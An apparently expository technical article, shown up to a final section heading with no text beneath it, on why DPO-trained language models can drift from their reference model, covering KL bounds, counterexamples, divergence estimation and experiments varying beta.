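# Keeping a DPO-trained model close to its reference: supervised losses, reference updates and on-policy data

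## How DPO ties a model to its reference, and why the tie can fail

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers usually apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and then to follow instructions by imitating good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score on it.

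Preference comparisons cover only a small part of what a model could write, so a model that trains hard on them can end up producing text on which nobody has expressed a preference. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the model, the reference model, which is usually the SFT checkpoint. A DPO-trained model can still drift a long way from its reference, even though DPO is derived from the same penalized objective and people often describe it as carrying the same penalty. Researchers have proposed several repairs: a supervised loss on the preferred responses, a penalty when the likelihood of those responses falls, updates to the reference model, new pairs generated by the model as it trains, and a direct penalty on the divergence. Many of these raise benchmark scores, but whether they also keep the model closer to where it started depends on what happens to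 the penalty in DPO's derivation.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The model being trained is a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is tiny for anything longer than a few words.

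To turn comparisons into a training signal, both RLHF and DPO usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred about 88% of the time. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Most of the trouble with DPO's constraint comes from this free constant.

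RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the mean, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, and $\beta$ sets its price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

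This problem has an exact solution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, derives it with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

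so the log-ratio of each response equals $r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant that all responses to the prompt share. Exponentiating and normalizing,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the reference reweighted towards high reward. Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible for a language model because the sum runs over every possible response, so RLHF uses reinforcement learning instead.

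DPO gets around $Z(x)$ by reading the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair, it cancels from the reward gap. Rafailov and colleagues put this gap into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and obtain the DPO loss:

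$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\beta$ times the log-ratio acts as a reward, called the implicit reward. A gradient step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight that shrinks as the implicit reward comes to rank the pair correctly. Training is logistic regression on stored text, so it needs no reward model and no sampling from the policy.

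### What the constraint would deliver

Suppose training really did arrive at $\pi^*$. How far from the reference could it be? Let the rewards for a prompt span a range $R$ from worst response to best. $Z(x)$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference, so it is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, and therefore

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x) \;\le\; \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\beta} = \frac{R}{\beta}.$$

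This holds for every response, including those no rater read. The KL divergence in the objective is an average of such log-ratios, so it has the same limit. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove a corresponding limit for RLHF in *The Importance of Online Data*, where the divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$ when the learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$.

The limit is loose. The Bradley–Terry model converts reward gaps into odds, so if raters would prefer the best response to the worst 99 times in 100, $R$ is about 4.6, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the cap is 46 nats. (A nat is the unit of divergence under natural logarithms, and each nat of log-ratio multiplies a probability by $e$.) If raters never disagreed, the reward gap would have to be infinite and there would be no cap. For bounded rewards, though, the cap is finite, shrinks as $\beta$ grows, and is guaranteed to hold everywhere.

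DPO inherits the guarantee if $\pi^*$ is the only minimizer of its loss. This is true when there are unlimited labels on every possible pair of responses to a prompt, from raters who obey Bradley–Terry. Minimizing the loss then determines the difference in log-ratio between any two responses, which fixes all the log-ratios up to one shared constant. Since probabilities must sum to one, the constant is fixed too, and $\pi^*$ is the only solution.

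Real datasets hold a handful of responses per prompt, often just two. Song and colleagues point out that the usual claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent requires the implicit reward to be correct for every prompt and every response, which they call unrealistic for any method that learns from samples. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) characterizes the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. That policy depends on how the chosen and rejected responses are distributed, and it gives more probability to responses that are more likely under the chosen distribution than under the rejected one. The paper concludes that DPO and RLHF may converge to very different policies.

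### Reverse KL, forward KL and whose samples they need

The divergence in the RLHF objective is the reverse KL. Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL, which is a different quantity:

$$\text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad \text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right].$$

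Reverse KL becomes large when the policy often generates text that the reference would almost never generate, while forward KL becomes large when the policy almost never generates text that the reference often does. A policy can have a low value on one and a very high value on the other.

Song and colleagues stress that reverse and forward KL also need different data. Estimating reverse KL requires responses from the current policy, which change as the policy changes. Forward KL uses responses from the reference, which a developer can generate once and store. RLHF samples from its policy throughout training, so its penalty applies to the responses the policy currently produces, although the penalty may be hard to estimate accurately. DPO does not sample from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues take its preference pairs from the SFT model, but they also allow for public datasets whose source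 model is unavailable, in which case they build a reference by fitting the chosen responses. The stored responses may therefore not be samples from the reference. Even when they are, the DPO loss uses the difference between the log-ratios in each pair, whereas forward KL would average the log-ratios over all responses.

### One equation for two probabilities

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han et al., 2025) explains the gap by counting equations and unknowns. Minimizing the DPO loss gives one equation for each pair, but there are two unknown probabilities.

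The paper's worked example uses a softened target in which the chosen response should win with probability 10/11, with $\beta = 1$ and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one. The reference odds are 2 to 1 and the target multiplies them by 10, so the loss is at its minimum whenever the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. This is true at (0.4, 0.02), where both responses have gained probability, and also at (0.001, 0.00005), where both have lost most of it. (The paper prints 0.0002 instead of 0.00005, which would give a ratio of 5.) As long as the ratio stays at 20, the loss remains at its minimum whether the two probabilities rise until they sum to one or fall arbitrarily close to zero.

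With ordinary labels, which mark the chosen response as the certain winner, no finite margin minimizes the loss, because a wider margin always lowers it a little further. Asadi and colleagues argue that this changes little, because developers stop training early, at some finite margin, which again fixes only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same observation about DPO's notion of a correct preference. The policy counts as ranking a pair correctly if this ratio has shifted toward the chosen response relative to the reference, even if both responses have become less likely.

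The DPO loss has no term for where the lost probability goes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that two policies can make the same progress on the preference objective while redistributing probability in very different ways, and describes a "squeezing" pattern in which probability gathers on outputs that were already likely under the model. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked a third response that had high probability after SFT, and found that its probability rose during DPO along with that of the chosen responses. This kind of drift could add little to the reverse KL, since the reference already gave such outputs high probability. The same loss of probability from the pair would increase the reverse KL far more if the probability moved to text that was nearly impossible under the reference.

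*Rethinking DPO* (2025) measured the total probability of the chosen and rejected responses over training and found that it gradually declined under DPO. The paper correctly infers that responses outside the data gained probability, since probabilities sum to one. However, this leaves open how far the policy as a whole has moved from its reference. Two particular responses of a few hundred tokens have almost none of the model's probability to begin with, so the loss is negligible on its own. It matters if similar responses, whose probabilities depend on the same parameters, also become less likely.

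### Three responses and one comparison

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses an example, credited to Xu and colleagues, that is small enough for every solution to be listed. It has no prompt and only three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which a beats b.

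Since the reference treats a and b alike, its terms cancel and the DPO loss becomes

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The loss reaches its minimum, zero, whenever b has no probability and a has some, no matter how much goes to c. Liu and colleagues give the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5) as one such solution, in which the probability of c, the worst response, has risen from 0.1 to 0.5. A neural network with a softmax output never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so training can only approach these solutions.

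All these solutions tie on the loss, but their reverse KL from the reference differs by a factor of almost four. A direct calculation gives:

| $\pi(a)$ | $\pi(b)$ | $\pi(c)$ | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 2.23 |

The top row is the solution closest to the reference. It removes b and keeps a and c in their original ratio of 4.5 to 1. As nearly all the mass moves to c, the divergence approaches $\log 10$, or 2.30. Forward KL is infinite for every row because the reference produces b 45% of the time and these policies never do.

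Any positive $\beta$ gives the same set of minimizers, although in the RLHF objective $\beta$ sets how heavily divergence from the reference is penalized. With the true rewards and $\beta = 1$, the RLHF objective has a single solution, roughly (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), at a reverse KL of 0.05 nats. That solution still produces b often, and it produces c about half as often as the reference did.

That comparison is somewhat too favorable to RLHF. A reward model fitted to the same single preference pair would have no information about c either, and might well assign it too high a reward. But whatever reward c gets, if the model's rewards span no more than $R$, the optimal RLHF policy cannot raise the log-ratio of c above $R/\beta$. DPO's only limit in this example is $\log 10$, which follows from the reference giving c a probability of 0.10. If the reference had given c a probability of one in a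 million, the limit would have been 13.8 nats.

### Accurate on the data and infinitely far away

A DPO policy need not stay close to its reference even with far more data than one comparison, as a counterexample by Song and colleagues shows. They assume that the implicit reward matches the true reward with a mean squared error of only $\varepsilon$ over responses drawn from the reference. This assumption is stronger than anything DPO's loss could guarantee, because the match includes the constant that comparisons cannot reveal.

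Take three responses again, and let the reference put all its probability on $y_1$ and $y_2$ and none on $y_3$. The ideal policy $\pi^*$ also lives entirely on $y_1$ and $y_2$. Now consider a policy whose implicit reward is too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on both of them:

$$\pi(y_i) = \pi^*(y_i)\, e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}, \qquad i = 1, 2.$$

The policy's mean squared error is exactly $\varepsilon$, so it meets the assumption. Its probabilities on $y_1$ and $y_2$ add up to $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, which is less than one, and the rest is on $y_3$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, about 9.5% of the policy's responses are ones the reference never produces. The log-ratio on $y_3$ is infinite, so the reverse KL is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

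The error is the same on both responses, so it cancels from their difference, and this policy has exactly the same DPO loss as $\pi^*$. With complete comparisons, normalization would have fixed the free constant. Here the constant stays free because $y_3$ can take the remaining probability.

The proposition shows that such a policy can satisfy the accuracy assumption, but not that gradient descent would find one. Zhao acknowledges that language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, but adds that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small, which makes the divergence very large rather than infinite.

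Song and colleagues give a second construction that needs no zero probabilities. One response has reference probability $1/n^4$, and the implicit reward is correct everywhere except on that response, where it is too high by $n$. The mean squared error is $n^2/n^4 = 1/n^2$, which vanishes as $n$ grows, while the forward KL grows at least as fast as $n/\beta - 4\log n$, up to vanishing terms. For $n = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, with true rewards between 0 and 1, the error is 0.01 and the forward KL exceeds 90 nats. The policy generates that one response almost every time, so the reverse KL is about $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats. A dataset with two responses per prompt would almost certainly not contain that response.

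What rules such cases out is coverage, meaning how far the responses in the data include those that the trained policy may produce. Song and colleagues state the strong version, global coverage, as the existence of a constant $C$ such that for every policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

If the candidate policies include ones that put all their probability on a single response, the condition means that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \ge 1/C$ for every response. Reverse KL then cannot exceed $\log C$, and they prove that an accurate DPO policy falls short of the optimum by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They also show that DPO has no guarantee without the condition.

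The problem is that $C$ is very large. Probabilities sum to one, so $C$ must be at least the number of possible responses. For responses of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, $\log C$ is at least about 519 nats. For a language model, global coverage therefore rules out an infinite divergence but almost nothing else.

RLHF needs only what Song and colleagues call local coverage, meaning that the ratio stays below some constant for policies whose reverse KL is at most $2R'/\beta$. This is enough because bounded rewards keep RLHF's optimal policy within that limit. They acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same counterexample if the reward model gave $y_3$ an unbounded score, and they exclude this by assumption. The assumption is reasonable, since developers routinely clip or normalize learned rewards. DPO's reward is a log-ratio of the policy itself and has no comparable limit. Song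 and colleagues propose HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss and adds a reverse-KL penalty on policy samples.

### When falling likelihood is the right answer

DPO can be working correctly even when the chosen response loses probability. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, a good policy should make both less likely, and Song and colleagues show how DPO can do this.

In the paper's example, each response has two features: $y_1$ has (1, 0), $y_2$ has (½, ½) and $y_3$ has (0, 1). The policy is a softmax over a weighted sum of the features, the reference is uniform, and the data compare only $y_1$ with $y_2$. If the true reward weights the features by 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and raters prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$. (The paper prints these weights the other way round, which would make $y_1$ the best response and contradict its conclusion.) The policy can fit this preference only by shifting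 weight to the second feature, and $y_3$ has the most of that feature. At $\beta = 1$, a policy that fits the preferences puts about 99% on $y_3$ and 1% on $y_2$, the chosen response, which had a probability of one in three under the reference. This policy is optimal under the RLHF objective, even though it is 1.04 nats from its reference in reverse KL.

Here, as in the example of Liu and colleagues, the shared features rather than the loss determined where the probability went. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses with 16 random features each and comparisons among only 50 of them. Both DPO and an online reinforcement-learning method lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. They then removed the features and gave each of 500 responses its own free parameter, with comparisons among half of them. DPO still raised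 the mean probability of the other half, even though the data held no information about their rewards. A language model lies between the two simulations, since it generalizes from one response to another, but imperfectly. A fall in the probability of the preferred responses is compatible with either simulation.

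## How divergence is measured, and how far beta controls it

Nobody can compute the reverse KL of a language model exactly, because the sum runs over every possible response. Researchers estimate it by sampling instead:

1. Take a set of prompts and let the trained policy write a response to each, at temperature 1, so that the tokens come from the policy's own distribution.
2. Run each response through both the policy and the starting model, and record the log-probability that each gives to every token.
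3. Subtract the starting model's log-probabilities from the policy's and add up the differences. This sum is the log-ratio of the response.
4. Average the log-ratios over all the responses.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, call this the Monte Carlo estimator. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples is the true KL. Sampling shortcuts can bias it. Lowering the temperature draws responses from a sharper distribution than the policy's, so the estimate no longer averages to the policy's KL. Capping response length biases the estimate downwards, because the missing tokens would have added to the divergence on average.

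### Nats per response and nats per token

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to grow with length. A policy that diverges by 0.1 nats per token diverges by 20 nats over 200 tokens and by 40 nats over 400. Papers report divergence both per token and per response. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) measured 0.83 nats per token in one DPO run, which would come to about 250 nats over 300 tokens.

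The RLHF penalty measures divergence in nats per response. A per-token figure can hide an increase in that total, because DPO often makes responses longer. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whose average output length rose from 205 to 359 at the best setting of $\beta$. If divergence per token stayed constant, the longer outputs alone would raise the divergence per response by 75%. They also found that, among frequent tokens, DPO lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token the most. Averaging over hundreds of tokens dilutes this change, even though that token's probability determines when the model stops writing.

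In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) regressed the log-ratios of sampled responses on their lengths. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models that had moved less from the reference. They take this as a sign that limited models rely on simple features. Some correlation would appear even without such reliance, because the log-ratio is a sum of per-token terms that are positive on average.

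### Sampling noise and the choice of prompts

If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 20 nats, averaging over 256 responses gives a standard error of 1.25 nats. This estimate can distinguish a divergence of 10 nats from one of 40, but not from one of 11. It can also be negative, although the true KL cannot, because some responses sampled from the policy are more likely under the starting model.

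Rare responses with large log-ratios are a worse problem, and a badly constrained policy may produce them. Suppose one response in a thousand is gibberish with a log-ratio of 1,000 nats. These responses add one nat to the KL, but a sample of 256 has a 77% chance of containing none.

Many RLHF libraries use a variant that John Schulman proposed in 2020, which adds $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x) - 1$ to each log-ratio. The added term averages to zero over the policy's responses and keeps each response's estimate from going negative. However, Amini and colleagues show that the variant's variance can be unbounded, because the added ratio becomes very large when the policy samples a response that is far more likely under the reference. Their own estimator keeps the sampled responses but replaces each token's log-ratio with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions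 at that position. Both models have already computed these distributions, so the change requires no extra forward passes. They prove that their estimator is unbiased and never has a higher variance than the Monte Carlo estimator. It also gave the most stable estimates when they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on positive movie reviews. If a rare kind of response is never sampled, the estimator can still miss the divergence after that response's first unusual token.

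The measured divergence depends on the prompts as well as the estimator. KL is defined separately for each prompt, and a published figure is an average over a set of prompts. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used held-out data from the same dataset that supplied the preference pairs, and so did Kruzhilov. Training on summaries of Reddit posts might also change how a model answers coding questions, and an average over Reddit posts would not show that change.

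### Why log-ratios on stored responses are not the reverse KL

DPO computes the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses at every step, so these are the numbers that papers usually plot. They are free, but they answer a different question. Let $D$ be the distribution that the chosen responses come from. Adding and subtracting $\log D(y \mid x)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, \pi).$$

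The average log-ratio on chosen responses therefore compares how well the two models fit the data. If it is zero, they fit equally well, but they may still be far apart. In the three-response example from the previous section, the reference gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A policy with probabilities of 0.45, 0 and 0.55 has a log-ratio of zero on the chosen response a, but its reverse KL is 0.94 nats.

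The plotted quantity is a divergence in one case. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses first, so $D$ is roughly $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The first term then vanishes, and the average log-ratio is minus the forward KL. This explains why the likelihood of chosen responses falls as a DPO policy moves away from its reference. But the approximation depends on where the responses came from, and many datasets contain text by other models. A clearly positive average also rules out the approximation, since forward KL cannot be negative. Raising the likelihood of chosen responses above its starting value therefore does not show that the forward KL is small, let alone the reverse KL.

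### Four tests for a repair

Four questions separate a repair that limits divergence from one that only improves results.

1. Is there a proof that reverse KL stays below some bound, and what does the proof assume? The bound of $2R'/\beta$ for RLHF needs bounded rewards, for instance, while global coverage gives a bound too large to be of any use.
2. Is the measured reverse KL to the starting model lower than plain DPO's, on the same prompts and with the same sampling? The starting model matters here because a method that keeps replacing its reference can stay close to the latest one while moving far from where it began.
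3. Is it also lower than that of DPO with a larger $\beta$, at equal quality? Any method can reduce divergence by learning less.
4. Does it stay low over long training? DPO's loss keeps rewarding wider margins, so a low value after a few hundred steps may only mean that the policy has not had time to move.

The third question is the hardest to answer because it requires a curve of quality against KL for each method and a properly tuned baseline. ORPO, a method without a reference model, appeared to beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. Liu, Liu and Cohan cite ORPO's score of 14.7, against 13.4 for Zephyr, a public DPO model trained at $\beta = 0.1$. When they lowered $\beta$ to 0.01, DPO scored 16.25, higher than ORPO.

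### Quality against KL as beta varies

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured such curves directly. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with seven values of $\beta$. They used DPO, which has a logistic loss, and two related methods, SLiC, which has a hinge loss, and IPO, which has a squared loss. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset, and they estimated KL on 256 held-out prompts, with responses of at most 512 tokens.

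A smaller $\beta$ led to a larger KL under all three losses. Quality first rose with KL and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. The 6.9-billion-parameter runs with weak constraints mostly did best after a quarter of the epoch. Their win rates then dropped while KL kept rising. A low KL at the end of a short run is therefore weak evidence that it would stay low with more training. Stopping early is also an easy way to limit divergence. The smallest model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones at the same settings and began to overoptimize almost immediately.

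To describe the curves, they borrowed a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who had studied RLHF with a "gold-standard" reward model standing in for human raters:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

When $b$ is positive, quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then declines. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula, so the data support the peak and decline more than this particular equation.

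IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same $\beta$, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimization. Its loss is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by a finite margin, $1/\beta$ in this version, so widening the gap further does not reduce the loss. But $\beta$ has a different effect in each loss, so the lower KL alone does not show that IPO is better than DPO with a larger $\beta$.

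A length penalty changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove overoptimization. For DPO, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics could not replace measurements of KL and win rate.

### What a larger beta cannot rule out

The DPO loss in the three-response example has the same minimizers at every $\beta$, which may seem odd if $\beta$ reliably moves KL in practice. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues show that the minimizers are also the same at every $\beta$ when two raters contradict each other about a pair.

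They also trained a small recurrent network on a tree of possible action sequences, using a single preference between two of them. At $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, a substantial share of the probability went to sequences outside the data. The DPO runs were noisy, and some kept much of the probability on the chosen sequence. The setup is deliberately extreme, since a real dataset holds thousands of comparisons, but the result fits the idea that $\beta$ acts on KL indirectly. A larger $\beta$ lets training settle at a narrower margin, which normally requires a smaller change to the parameters, and the parameters determine the probabilities of all the other responses.

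### How small should beta be?

Liu, Liu and Cohan ran the best-known sweep of $\beta$ on instruction-following models. They started from mistral-7b, the SFT model from which Zephyr was trained, and tulu-2-7b, an SFT model based on Llama 2. They trained each for three epochs on the 64,000 pairs of UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers graded by GPT-4, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation loss. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

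| $\beta$ | mistral-7b | tulu-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

The best values of $\beta$ are five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects used, and are close to the point where training fails. For tulu-2-7b, halving $\beta$ from 0.02 to 0.01 dropped the score below the untrained model's.

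A small $\beta$ helps DPO overcome the reference's own ranking of responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, mistral-7b gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one in only 49.5% of validation pairs, compared with 70.4% at $\beta = 0.005$. But as $\beta$ fell, the probabilities of a small set of tokens moved far from those under the reference, with average log-ratios as extreme as $-10$, a reduction by a factor of about 22,000. Liu, Liu and Cohan computed these token statistics on validation responses and did not report KL, which they describe as hard to estimate because of its variance. Their sweep therefore relates quality to $\beta$ but not to divergence.

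Removing the reference from the loss gave worse results. With the policy's log-probability alone as the reward, mistral-7b scored 12.84 at best, and its outputs grew to an average length of 745.

Liu, Liu and Cohan also tried stronger models as the reference. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, mistral-7b's score rose to 20.25, about the same as the reference's own score of 20.55. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 34.40 on its own, but as a reference it brought mistral-7b only to 15.37, less than with mistral-7b's own SFT checkpoint. For tulu-2-7b, the Llama reference raised the score slightly, to 11.17, while the Mistral reference lowered it. They suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained, because the two models in each successful pair came from the same family.

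The best $\beta$ with a suitable stronger reference was 1.0. In the ideal solution, a $\beta$ this large keeps the policy close to its reference. Because the reference here is a different model from the one being trained, the policy has to move away from its starting point to get close to it.

### Gradient size and gradient direction

Liu and colleagues, who gave the three-response example, argue that $\beta$ cannot prevent overoptimization because it changes only the scale of DPO's gradient and not its direction. Write $\Delta$ for the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A gradient step on one pair moves the parameters along

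$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

For a single pair the claim is correct, since $\beta$ appears only in the weight in front. But training adds up many pairs, and $\beta$ changes their weights relative to each other. Suppose the policy has not yet separated one pair, so $\Delta = 0$, while another pair has $\Delta = 20$. The first pair has 1.1 times the weight of the second at $\beta = 0.01$, 4.2 times at $\beta = 0.1$, and about 11,000 times at $\beta = 0.5$. The sum therefore points in quite different directions depending on $\beta$. Its direction is independent of $\beta$ only when all margins are equal, as at the first step, when the policy still equals its reference. The paper's introduction has a more careful version of the claim, in which $\beta$ controls the scale "per training example".

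A weaker form of the argument still holds. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the update is a positively weighted sum of the same differences, so $\beta$ cannot add a separate term that raises the probability of the chosen response or keeps the probability of text outside the data low.

Lowering $\beta$ weakens the constraint on divergence but also shrinks the initial gradient, so it does not always increase KL. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset with plain stochastic gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. KL barely moved at the smallest $\beta$, 0.0005, but reached 0.83 nats per token at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. The initial gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%, so a very small $\beta$ acted like a very small learning rate.

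Kruzhilov models this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops when its gradient weight falls to some tolerance $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ and solving for the margin gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

When $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the weight is under the tolerance from the start and the policy hardly moves. The margin is widest when $\beta$ is near $4.6\tau$ and shrinks again for larger $\beta$. The fitted tolerance was about 0.0006, so the policy hardly moves when $\beta$ is below 0.0012, and the margin peaks near 0.0028. Most published values of $\beta$ are well above that peak, where a larger $\beta$ means less divergence. But $\tau$ combines the effects of the learning rate schedule, the length of training and the noise in the gradients, so these thresholds do not carry over to other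 set-ups. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient, partly hide the effect until $\beta$ is very small.

The loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$, so two runs with different $\beta$ can also have almost the same loss curve while their KL differs several-fold. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss in which $\beta$ no longer sets the size of the update. This loss has the same minimizers as DPO for any positive $\beta$, so it makes $\beta$ easier to tune but doesn't remove the solutions far from the reference.

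*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports KL figures for an online version of DPO that keeps generating new pairs. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak quality rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points and the accompanying KL value from 0.061 to 0.887. The KL values were smoothed before plotting, and some came out negative, so the paper warns against reading a safe level of divergence from them.

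### A separate beta for each pair

Since one $\beta$ rarely suits every pair, several methods vary it. β-DPO (2024) adjusts it during training using statistics of the implicit reward margin. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that this does not give each pair its own value, and proposes ε-DPO to do so. ε-DPO perturbs $\beta$ slightly for each pair and adapts it based on whether the policy's preference for the chosen response changes monotonically. *SP^2DPO* (2026) also sets $\beta$ for each pair, using a language model to help.

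DPO's derivation allows $\beta$ to vary as long as it depends only on the prompt, because $\beta(x) \log Z(x)$ still cancels within a pair. The ideal policy then has a log-ratio of at most $R/\beta(x)$ on each prompt. If two pairs share a prompt but have different values of $\beta$, no single KL penalty corresponds to the loss. Varying $\beta$ across prompts around a fixed average loosens the limit on the mean KL, because the average of $1/\beta(x)$ is larger than one over the average of $\beta(x)$. With half the prompts at 0.02 and half at 0.18, the average $\beta$ is 0.1, but the limit is about $28R$, compared with $10R$ for a constant $\beta$ of 0.1.

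## Adding a supervised loss on chosen responses

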